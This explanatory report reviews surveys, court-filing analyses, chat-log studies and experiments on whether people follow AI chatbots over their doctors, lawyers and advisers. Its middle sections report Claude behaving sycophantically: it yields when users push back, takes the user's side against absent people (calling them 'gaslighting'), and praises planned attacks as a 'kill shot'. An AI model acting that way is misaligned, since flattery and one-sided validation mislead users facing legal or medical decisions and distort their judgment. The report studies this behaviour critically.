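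Lawyers who talk about bad chatbot advice also have money at stake. Axios reports that they worry AI could reduce the hours they can bill. A lawyer who calls a claim weak may also be wrong. A client whose chatbot says they have a "killer case" would do well to ask the lawyer what the chatbot overlooked and judge how specific the answer is.

Other professionals welcome patients' research. PBS quotes Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, as saying he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions than they used to have". KEYT's *The health secret 1 in 5 patients keep from their doctors* describes a February 2026 survey for Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, in which 77 percent of about 1,000 healthcare providers felt positive about patients using AI for health. Yet more than one in five patients had hidden their AI use from a doctor.

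Part of the explanation may be that doctors seem less welcoming than they think. In Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations*, only 3 percent of doctors and nurses said they try to steer the conversation away from what a patient found with AI, but patients were much more likely to describe them as dismissive. In the Gallup survey, 21 percent of recent users said they turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them.

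Published accounts from financial advisers are much harder to find than those from doctors and lawyers, perhaps because a client who ignores an adviser doesn't end up in hospital or in court.

### What the surveys asked

To measure how often chatbots displace professionals, pollsters would have to ask people who have a lawyer, doctor or adviser whether they acted against that person's advice because of a chatbot. Pollsters asked broader questions in the large surveys from 2025 and 2026.

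Three surveys roughly agree on how many people use chatbots for health. KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32 percent had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 34 percent said they ever did so for at least one of eight listed reasons. Gallup's figure from late 2025 was 25 percent. Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) gives a far higher number, probably because its wording and sampling differ. Merck Manuals offers an AI search tool, so it has an interest in the subject.

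Many of these users have a doctor and use chatbots to check or understand what the doctor told them. In Pew's survey, 22 percent of all adults used chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Edelman (2026), a public relations firm, surveyed about 16,000 people in 16 countries. It found that 35 percent used AI to manage their health, and 74 percent of those, or about a quarter of all respondents, used it to get another opinion on a diagnosis. Nobody has measured how many people go on to drop their doctor, but if even one in a hundred of the Americans in Pew's 22 percent did, that would be more than half a million people.

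Gallup asked the most careful question about staying away from a doctor, in a survey of more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* records that the survey asked people who had used AI for health whether they had failed to see a provider "you otherwise would have seen" because of what the AI told them. Among recent users, 14 percent said yes.

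That wording covers the cause of the decision, and a month is short enough for respondents to remember. But they had to guess what they would have done without the chatbot, and the provider could have been someone they had never met. Some of the skipped visits may also have been unnecessary.

Raynes and Maese project the result to 14 million adults, which is hard to reproduce from their headline figure. A quarter of roughly 265 million American adults is about 66 million, and 14 percent of that is about nine million. Gallup may have counted users more broadly here than in the headline, since 2,407 people, over 40 percent of the sample, answered the question.

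King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) has a slightly higher figure from a vaguer question. The pollster Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults in March 2026. Of the 866 who had used chatbots for health advice or support, 21 percent said they had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. That is about 9 percent of the whole sample. The question covers any past decision, however minor, and 39 percent of users said they had turned to a chatbot because they weren't sure their concern was serious enough for a doctor. If the concern wasn't serious enough, the chatbot saved time for both them and the doctor. In the same survey, 76 percent of users said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice.

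Of users who had sought advice about their physical health, 58 percent told KFF they had later seen a doctor or other provider. For mental health, the figure was 42 percent. The gap is probably real, although KFF puts the margin of error at 6 points for the larger group and 8 for the smaller. Users who didn't follow up weren't necessarily avoiding professionals, because their symptoms may have gone away or they may only have been curious.

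Others had no professional to leave. About one in five users in KFF's poll said a major reason they used AI was that they couldn't afford to see a provider. A similar share said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, a reason given by 38 percent of users under 30. In Gallup's survey, 32 percent of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. Many of these figures don't distinguish poor patients who follow a chatbot and see nobody from patients who leave a doctor.

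Edelman's survey asked people whether they had disregarded a provider's guidance in favour of advice from friends, family or social media, but the question did not cover chatbots. About six in ten of those who believed three or more disputed health claims, such as that raw milk is healthier than pasteurized, said they had. Fortune (2025) reports from the previous year's survey that 45 percent of adults aged 18 to 34 had disregarded a provider in favour of advice from friends or family in the past year, and 38 percent in favour of advice from social media.

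These numbers are a high baseline for judging the effect of chatbots. A patient who ignores a doctor because of a chatbot might otherwise have done so because of a cousin or a video, and the chatbot's advice may well be better than theirs.

The most alarming number comes from a survey by eHealth, a company that sells health insurance. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* reports that almost two thirds of Americans who had asked AI for medical advice acted on it without consulting a doctor. The survey doesn't separate people who overruled a doctor from those who never had a reason to see one, such as someone who asked about a sore throat and drank more tea.

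Some survey answers may also be wrong. A patient who hides missed doses from a doctor may hide them from a pollster too. Others may exaggerate the chatbot's role, such as people who had already decided to cancel an appointment and later remembered the chatbot's answer as their reason. A better survey would start with people who had received a professional's recommendation in the past year, then ask whether a chatbot had contradicted it and what they did. Even then, researchers would need medical records to find out whether the professional or the chatbot was right.

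### Trust in chatbots and in experts

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a survey of trust, which is easier to ask about than behaviour. In December 2025, 2,002 adults each rated several sources of information on two of six topics. On legal matters, 69 percent trusted chatbots at least somewhat, as did 67 percent on health, but fewer than one in five trusted them "very much" on either. People trusted experts more on both topics.

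Participants who used chatbots at least weekly were 3 to 4.5 times as likely to trust them, depending on the topic. Regular use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. The sample also leans toward chatbot enthusiasts, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people volunteer for studies. About 93 percent of their participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in an Ipsos survey for the BBC in 2026.

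A person can trust a chatbot somewhat and still follow the lawyer when the two disagree. Enock and Margetts had participants rate each source separately, so their results don't show which one people would follow in a disagreement. The King's College London survey did ask about a disagreement, between a doctor's diagnosis and an AI tool approved by the National Health Service. Fifty-five percent wanted a second doctor to review the case before anyone made a decision, and only 7 percent would have followed the AI. These answers reflect what people think should happen in an invented case, and someone who is frightened or angry with a real doctor may behave differently.

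The surveys on legal advice are weaker. Hollenbeck (2026), in *Survey*, writes that 65 percent of Americans have turned to a chatbot for legal help, but Hollenbeck is a content manager for Rev, which markets AI tools to law firms. In a law firm's survey on Stacker, 42 percent said they would ask AI before calling a lawyer, but this doesn't measure how many people drop a lawyer they already have. Enock and Margetts didn't include money among their six topics, so their survey doesn't fill the gap on financial advice either.

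### Court filings written with AI

Researchers can check court filings for signs of chatbot use without relying on litigants to remember or admit it. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of filings by people representing themselves without a lawyer.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, produced the best-known figures. They took a random sample of 1,600 complaints from US federal civil cases, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 1 percent of the complaints from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the shares for the years between as 3.5 percent in 2024 and 10.5 percent in 2025. The 2026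 figure represents only 36 complaints and has a margin of error of about five points either way, but the rise since 2023 is too steep to be chance.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI-text detectors often wrongly flag people who write English as a second language, and that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for Pangram didn't use legal text. Shah and Levy's own check answers this fairly well. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints they tested from before ChatGPT's spread, some of which were presumably by non-native speakers. Missed AI text is a more worrying error. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's success rate from 70.3 to 4.6 percent, so litigants who reword a chatbot's draft may go unnoticed, and the true share of complaints written with AI could be higher.

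*The New Pro Se* (2026) reports a lower figure using a different method. It flagged complaints by features of their writing style and set the threshold by how often older, human-written complaints showed the same features. After subtracting that baseline, it flagged 13.9 percent of complaints written without a standard form since generative AI appeared. That figure covers the whole period rather than only the latest months, which may explain much of the difference.

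It is also unclear whether people without lawyers wrote all the flagged documents in Shah and Levy's sample. Shah and Levy introduce the sample as "federal civil complaints", while Georgetown Law describes it as filings by self-represented litigants. If the sample includes complaints written by lawyers, part of the 18 percent reflects lawyers' own use of AI.

Excluding prisoners' cases, self-represented cases rose from a long-run average of about 11 percent of federal civil cases to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Chatbots could have caused this by persuading clients to drop their lawyers or by enabling people to sue who would otherwise have given up, so the increase alone doesn't show that anyone fired a lawyer. Georgetown Law points out that filings by represented parties also rose, by nearly 8 percent between 2020 and 2025. Those filings would probably have fallen if many clients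 had been leaving their lawyers, so new litigants seem the more likely explanation.

AI may not explain the whole rise in self-representation. Georgetown Law notes that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that the self-represented share also grew from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012, when many households were in financial trouble. Shah and Levy say they can't prove a causal effect, though they find the recent jump hard to explain without AI. Their sample of complaints would also miss clients who fire their lawyers after a case has begun, as Dela Torre did after her settlement, because the lawyer has usually written the complaint by then.

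Before chatbots, self-represented litigants lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Results have hardly changed since then. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports from Shah and Levy's data that judges dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before AI and 63 percent afterward, while settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent. Fewer than 1 percent ended in a win in either period. A settlement can be a good result, so the small rise may mean that some people are doing better.

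Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, compared complaints with and without signs of AI writing. According to MLex, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse. Chatbots may attract people with weak claims that several lawyers have already refused, and those people would probably have lost without AI too. For clients who already have a lawyer, the relevant question is how the same case would have gone if the lawyer had stayed on, and neither study tests that.

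Some litigants do benefit from using AI. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that Judge Braswell finds errors in AI-assisted filings but can often follow the arguments better than when litigants write alone. This could help people who have good claims but write poorly.

Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports on Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach who is suing over the loss of his jobs. He says he lost them after filing a complaint about discrimination against female athletes. A magistrate judge in Oklahoma fined him $500 over an AI hallucination and warned of a more severe penalty next time. Brownfield is contesting the fine and preparing for trial, a stage few self-represented litigants reach. Judges have warned or punished self-represented workers over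 similar AI errors in more than a dozen suits.

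## What records of real conversations show

Unlike surveys, chat records don't depend on people remembering what a chatbot answered or admitting that they asked. AI companies hold most of these records and rarely let outsiders read them. Anthropic has published the most detailed analyses, so the best evidence concerns Claude rather than ChatGPT, the chatbot in the lawsuits.

### How Anthropic counted requests for guidance

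For its April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million conversations on Claude's website from March and April. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Anthropic then used a version of Claude to pick out conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do ("Should I…?"), leaving out requests for facts or general opinions. This produced 37,657 conversations, about 6 percent of the 639,000. To protect privacy, staff checked the grading by hand only on a small set of conversations that users had agreed to share.

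The definition probably misses some people who are about to go against a doctor's advice. The sample includes patients who ask "Should I stop taking this drug?" but may leave out those who ask what usually happens when people stop taking it.

The classifier then sorted the conversations into nine domains by main topic. Health and wellness made up 27 percent, or about 10,000 conversations, and personal finance 11 percent, or about 4,100. Career questions made up 26 percent and relationships 12 percent. Anthropic doesn't give a separate share for legal questions, which are part of the remaining quarter.

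Legal questions may be fairly rare, but they were the most likely to be serious. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that 94 percent of the study's legal conversations had high or extremely high stakes, compared with 81 percent for health and 80 percent for finance. Claude acknowledged its limits in 47 percent of all guidance conversations and in 72 percent of those with very high stakes. Anthropic says Claude appropriately acknowledges its limits in such cases, which is generous if more than a quarter of them had no caveat.

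### Sycophancy and pushback

A classifier measured sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of guidance conversations. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality, where Claude sometimes played along as a fortune teller.

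The average sycophancy rate for health, law, money and the other domains must therefore be lower than 9 percent. Spirituality made up less than 5 percent of the conversations, according to ThePrint. Spirituality and relationships together account for about half of the sycophantic conversations, so the rate across the other domains is roughly 5 percent.

Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 percent where they didn't. Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations and an average of 15 percent in other domains. Anthropic thinks pushback has this effect because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and gets only the user's side of the story. If Claude tells a client that her lawyer's letter looks sound and she doesn't like that answer, she can keep objecting until it changes.

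Pushback may not cause the whole difference, because people probably argue more in heated disputes, where Claude might have flattered them anyway. Changing an answer is also sometimes right, as when a patient points out that Claude's reassurance overlooked a blood test. The classifier has to distinguish this from giving in to someone who merely insists. ThePrint reports that 38 percent of users added new details partway through, so many changed answers may have been justified.

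Anthropic also tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which an earlier model had been sycophantic, as if the earlier answers were their own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test is hard because a model that has just agreed that someone is manipulative must contradict itself to give a fairer answer. But Anthropic chose these conversations because they had gone wrong, so the result can't be used to estimate how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary use.

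### Judging an absent partner or an absent lawyer

In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. A client who asks a chatbot about her lawyer also gives only her side. Dela Torre allegedly asked whether she was being gaslighted, a question someone might also ask about a husband.

This similarity is an inference. Anthropic didn't analyze conversations about users' own lawyers or doctors separately, so it's unknown how sycophantic Claude was in them.

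The comparison is also imperfect because professional advice usually contains claims that a chatbot can check, such as whether signing a release normally bars a second lawsuit or whether a dose is within the usual range. A chatbot can't look up why a partner didn't call. The 25 percent rate for relationships is therefore probably a better guide to questions about a professional's motives or tone, and the lower rate to questions about the advice itself, though some users will ask both in the same conversation.

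### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious problem, "situational disempowerment", in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the *potential* for these distortions.

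All three could happen to the hypothetical client with the disappointing letter. A chatbot could give her a false picture of her chances at trial (reality distortion). It could decide for her that standing up to her employer matters more than the money (value judgment distortion). Or it could write the email firing her lawyer, which she sends unchanged even though it doesn't reflect what she wants (action distortion).

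A small model first screened out conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears they have a rare disease because of generic symptoms. The grade is "none" if Claude answers that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the disease without caveats. The grader can't check whether the user has the disease, so a confident answer gets the same grade whether it is right or wrong.

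Severe cases were rare, as these approximate rates from Anthropic's summary show.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential as moderate or severe in roughly 5 percent of conversations about health, 3 percent of those about law and government, and just over 1 percent of those about business and finance. Conversations about relationships again had the highest rate, about 8 percent in the paper's text and 9.5 percent in Anthropic's chart.

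Sharma and colleagues also had a model group similar conversations and describe each group, and some of the descriptions come close to displacement. In one group, Claude passed judgment on people in legal disputes and other conflicts, called them "gaslighting" or "abusive", and praised users' planned attacks as a "kill shot". In another, users who relied heavily on Claude dismissed other help, including therapy that "never fixed it for six years", and some avoided other support even when Claude recommended it. Six years of therapy without improvement may be a good reason to try something else, and Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of these users had a therapist at the time or left one.

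### Users who treat Claude as an authority

Sharma and colleagues graded how far users deferred to Claude. Telling it "you're the expert on this" counted as mild, "you know better than me" as moderate, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as severe. About 1 in 3,900 conversations reached the severe level. Users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser, though some called it "Master". The grader also mistakenly flagged some conversations in which users had Claude call *them* "Master".

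The more users deferred to Claude, the more likely the conversation was to have moderate or severe potential for distortion. In conversations with that potential, users who deferred more also showed more signs of having adopted a false belief or done something they regretted. This doesn't prove that deference caused the harm, since people in a crisis may both defer more and make worse decisions.

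Deferring to an expert is often sensible, as Sharma and colleagues point out about medical professionals. They also use a doctor to illustrate disempowerment potential, because a doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health. A client can be persuaded to leave a lawyer without submitting to Claude. She may treat it as a clever friend with better arguments than the lawyer's, which would count as mild deference at most. The rarity of severe deference therefore gives little reassurance that this kind of persuasion is rare.

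Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had written, which they often regretted. But ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them.

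A client who wrongly believes that her lawyer cheated her would presumably rate the conversation well, at least until her case fails. Another client might give the same rating because Claude correctly spotted her lawyer's mistake. Developers therefore can't safely treat a thumbs up as evidence of good advice, yet models may learn from such ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 invented prompts, it didn't score disempowering answers much higher than others, but it didn't reliably score them lower either.

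### How a very low rate becomes a large number

Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in 0.076 percent of Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure. At the same rate, it would have 76,000 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion every day.

Small grading errors grow in the same way. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, 100 million conversations a day would produce about 50,000 false alarms, and only about 26,000 of the 76,000 would be real. Missed cases would raise the true number again, and the first screening missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

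Sharma and colleagues compared the grader's ratings with those of humans, and more than 95 percent were within one level of each other. This agreement supports the broad pattern, but one level separates moderate from severe, so the check is too coarse to confirm a rate as low as 0.076 percent. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their results as precise.

The 76,000 are also conversations rather than people, and most of them may have done no harm. Other chatbots may have different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users. If a chatbot caught a professional's serious mistake just as rarely, it would still give 76,000 useful warnings a day, but nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

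### Records from OpenAI and independent researchers

OpenAI has published much less about what happens in its users' conversations. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. Seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defines as 8am to 5pm. Most hours of the week fall outside that window, though OpenAI presents the figure as a sign that people need help when clinics are closed.

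OpenAI doesn't report how often ChatGPT contradicts a user's doctor, or anything about legal conversations. Its document also argues for policies the company wants, and all its stories are successes. In one, a woman in San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital. This is a single case that OpenAI chose, but the advice was good and led the mother to see doctors.

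Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, on the companies' reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public collection of real conversations intended to fill that gap.

Anthropic has let a few outside groups study its data. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed their own questions about 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the questions and gave the researchers only aggregate results. Of nine fields, legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes, with about 24 percent of conversations in the top category.

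Users mostly stayed in charge of these conversations. Claude did most of the work in only 4.9 percent of cases involving personal medical guidance. On high-stakes tasks in general, users copied Claude's answer unchanged 13 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent on trivial tasks. These figures suggest that most people don't obey a chatbot blindly, but a patient who questions every answer could still hide the result from a doctor.

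People also seem to tell chatbots a lot about their health. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a classifier found personal health information in about 21 percent of some 179,000 ChatGPT conversations. About 16 percent of the conversations with health information, or between 3 and 4 percent of the total, described current symptoms or readings such as pain, rashes or vital signs. The smaller figure is more useful for studying displacement, because a user who mentions only their age and exercise routine may have no doctor's advice for the chatbot to contradict.

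*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers real conversations in four countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria. Between 46 and 64 percent of the health conversations were about the user's own health. The answers did not become safer as OpenAI upgraded its models, so Anthropic's progress on sycophancy may not carry over to medical safety or to other companies' chatbots.

The way people ask questions may be part of the problem. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations from public datasets. Some users left out relevant context and asked leading questions that could draw sycophantic answers. Users sent an average of only two or three messages per conversation, which gave the chatbot little chance to ask for the missing context.

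### Errors that are hard to catch

Automatic graders can make ordinary advice look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude tends to assume the worst when it describes groups of conversations. It may relabel legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" or call a correct answer overconfident because it lacked caveats. Anthropic had checked the accuracy of Claude's descriptions of conversation topics, but not of its judgments about a model's behaviour. This casts some doubt on the "kill shot" and therapy groups in *Who's in Charge?*, but less on the main rates, which Sharma and colleagues checked separately.

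The wording of a question can also greatly change the result. In Anthropic's study, a grader rated 94 percent of legal conversations high-stakes. In the study by Shao and colleagues, the figure was about 24 percent for legal and financial conversations. The two studies used different samples and definitions. Shao and colleagues reserved their top category for tasks that were irreversible or had major public, financial or legal impact.

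When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the grader in Shao and colleagues' study judged the outcome productive in 81.5 percent of cases. Anthropic, however, found more sycophancy after users pushed back. The same change of mind by Claude could therefore count as productive in one study and sycophantic in the other.

Researchers would normally settle such doubts by reading some of the conversations. Anthropic (2026), which describes the programme that supplied Shao and colleagues' data, concedes that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats. Shao and colleagues instead developed their grading instructions on public conversations. For each question, they compared the grader with human labels on ten conversations and revised the instructions until accuracy rose from 56 percent to 100 percent. This is weak evidence that the grader was accurate on a quarter of a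 million other conversations, because the sample was small and had already guided the revisions.

Even a perfect grader would have only the user's account. If Claude contradicted a doctor, the grader couldn't tell whether that had prevented a mistake or caused one.

### What users did next, and whom else they could have asked

Some users report back later. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048 percent of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent that they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. These rates are probably too low, because users who regret something may never return to tell Claude, and those who still wrongly believe their lawyer was dishonest don't yet know there is anything to report.

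The researchers also examined each conversation on its own. A patient might ask about side effects on Monday, plan a lower dose on Thursday and mention a cancelled appointment two weeks later, each time in a new chat. No single transcript would show the whole sequence. Reporters could follow three years of Wan's messages and compare them with what happened to her, which gave a far clearer picture of her death than any of these large samples could have.

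In Anthropic's guidance study, 22 percent of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had consulted a professional. The other 78 percent may well have had a doctor or lawyer they didn't mention, so the figure can't show how many people were seeking a second opinion and how many had nobody else.

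It is also unclear whom users would have asked without Claude. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. Interviews would again depend on people's memories, but researchers could check those against the chats if users agreed to share them.

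## Experiments on whether people prefer and follow a chatbot over a professional

Most experimenters who study chatbot advice have compared how people rate a chatbot's and a professional's answers to the same question. Far fewer have shown participants an open disagreement between a chatbot and a professional and made them choose between the two.

### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 288 UK adults in total. The experiments used 18 short legal questions modelled on posts in a Reddit forum, six each on traffic, planning and property law. In one question, a landlord who had promised that a dog was fine threatens to evict the tenant for keeping one. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, answered all 18 questions. Three UK lawyers answered the questions in their own specialties without seeing ChatGPT's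 answers.

In the first experiment, 100 participants each read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one. Half of the participants saw who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated this with 78 new people, none of whom saw who had written the answers.

| Average willingness to act (1–9) | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
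|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's answers than on the lawyers' when the source was hidden. When the source was shown, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant, mostly because the lawyers' answers scored higher when participants knew lawyers had written them. But the evidence that showing the source changes the gap is weak. By one statistical measure, the data are only about 1.6 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. All the averages were around 7, so participants were fairly willing to act on advice from either source.

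In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed whether a lawyer or ChatGPT had written each answer. Given one answer from each, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lay people "can distinguish" the two, as the paper's subtitle states, but only slightly better than chance.

Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers began with phrases such as "As a lawyer". Schneiders and colleagues removed these phrases for the guessing experiment but not for the first two, so some participants in the hidden-source groups read answers worded as if a lawyer had written them. These three answers may have slightly increased the preference for ChatGPT, but they probably can't explain all of it.

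ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but harder to read. They scored 72 on Lix, a readability scale on which 60 already counts as very difficult, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this.

They also didn't check whether the advice was accurate, and in at least one example ChatGPT and the lawyer gave conflicting answers. A homeowner says the council has rejected a planned metal fence. ChatGPT advises complying with the council. The lawyer says a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a place such as a conservation area. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT might give up a fence they were allowed to build. No participant saw both answers,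 so none had to choose between them.

### Medical answers, accurate and inaccurate

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, and 44 percent of the answers fell into a low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed a selection of these answers and the doctors' replies to three groups of about 100 people.

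The first group tried to guess who had written each answer and was right only about half the time. The second group rated the answers without knowing the source. They judged 95 percent of GPT-3's accurate answers to be valid, 87 percent of its inaccurate ones and 81 percent of the doctors'. Their average trust ratings on a five-point scale were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85, respectively. Ratings for the inaccurate answers and the doctors' answers did not differ significantly, and participants said they would be about as likely to follow either.

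This is worrying, but less so than the paper's title suggests. An answer could count as low-accuracy if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so the low-accuracy group includes vague or incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. The doctors' replies were also an imperfect standard. Six other physicians, who didn't know which answers came from GPT-3 and which from doctors, found no significant difference in accuracy between them. So participants who trusted the two equally may have been roughly right on average, even though they couldn't pick out the bad answers.

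In one pair of answers, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, explains that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and describes how to drain it. GPT-3 replies that surgery may help but that "this is not guaranteed". A patient who read only GPT-3's answer would have little reason to suspect that it left out the usual cause.

The third group saw a random label on the answers. This group trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more with the label "Doctor" than with "AI", but the label made no clear difference for GPT-3's inaccurate answers. Otherwise, labels had little effect.

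### Experiments with newer models

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and GPT-4o is also outdated. More recent experiments have mostly repeated the finding that people like a language model's text when they judge it on its own, but few of the humans compared with the models were professionals.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, compared answers to Reddit users struggling with self-discipline. Without being told the sources, they ranked answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human comment, even though they recognized the models' answers as AI more readily. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on most measures, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give advice that people like better. The human advice came from forum volunteers, and a lawyer or therapist might have done better.

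*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies, reports that direct comparisons in medicine have mixed results but often favour AI. In one 2023 study, evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's 78.6 percent of the time. The review adds that people might still prefer a physician's answer when the advice has to be very specific to their case. Most advice from someone's own doctor or lawyer has to be that specific.

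Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) found the opposite for financial advice in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote several versions of the advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation. One was in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, and another was in the structured style of a certified financial planner. The 285 US participants rated the planner's style higher on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. When the advice had no label, they still rated the planner's style higher on eight. The widest gap was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation.

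Kapadia and colleagues' result suggests that the preference for ChatGPT's legal answers won't hold for every subject and style. It doesn't show that people prefer financial planners to chatbots, because most of the differences were small, the researchers created the texts for the experiment, and a chatbot can also write like a planner.

### Whether people act on the advice

Participants may rate advice highly, or say they would follow it, without acting on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, came closer to measuring what people do in a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks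 later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

So did 59.5 percent of the control group, who had presumably received tips about their hobbies. The high rate therefore partly reflects how easy it is to follow, or say one has followed, some suggestion from a 20-minute conversation. The trial also had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a doctor.

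In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. A language model graded how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and more than 60 percent of participants followed advice in the upper categories. Among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent followed the advice, the lowest share for any level of severity.

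Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't become more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. They may be right, but following consequential advice can also be sensible, as when a chatbot suggests having a lump examined. The study couldn't test whether people would follow dangerous advice, such as a plan to stop a prescribed drug, because most participants brought fairly minor problems and a filter replaced potentially harmful answers before anyone saw them.

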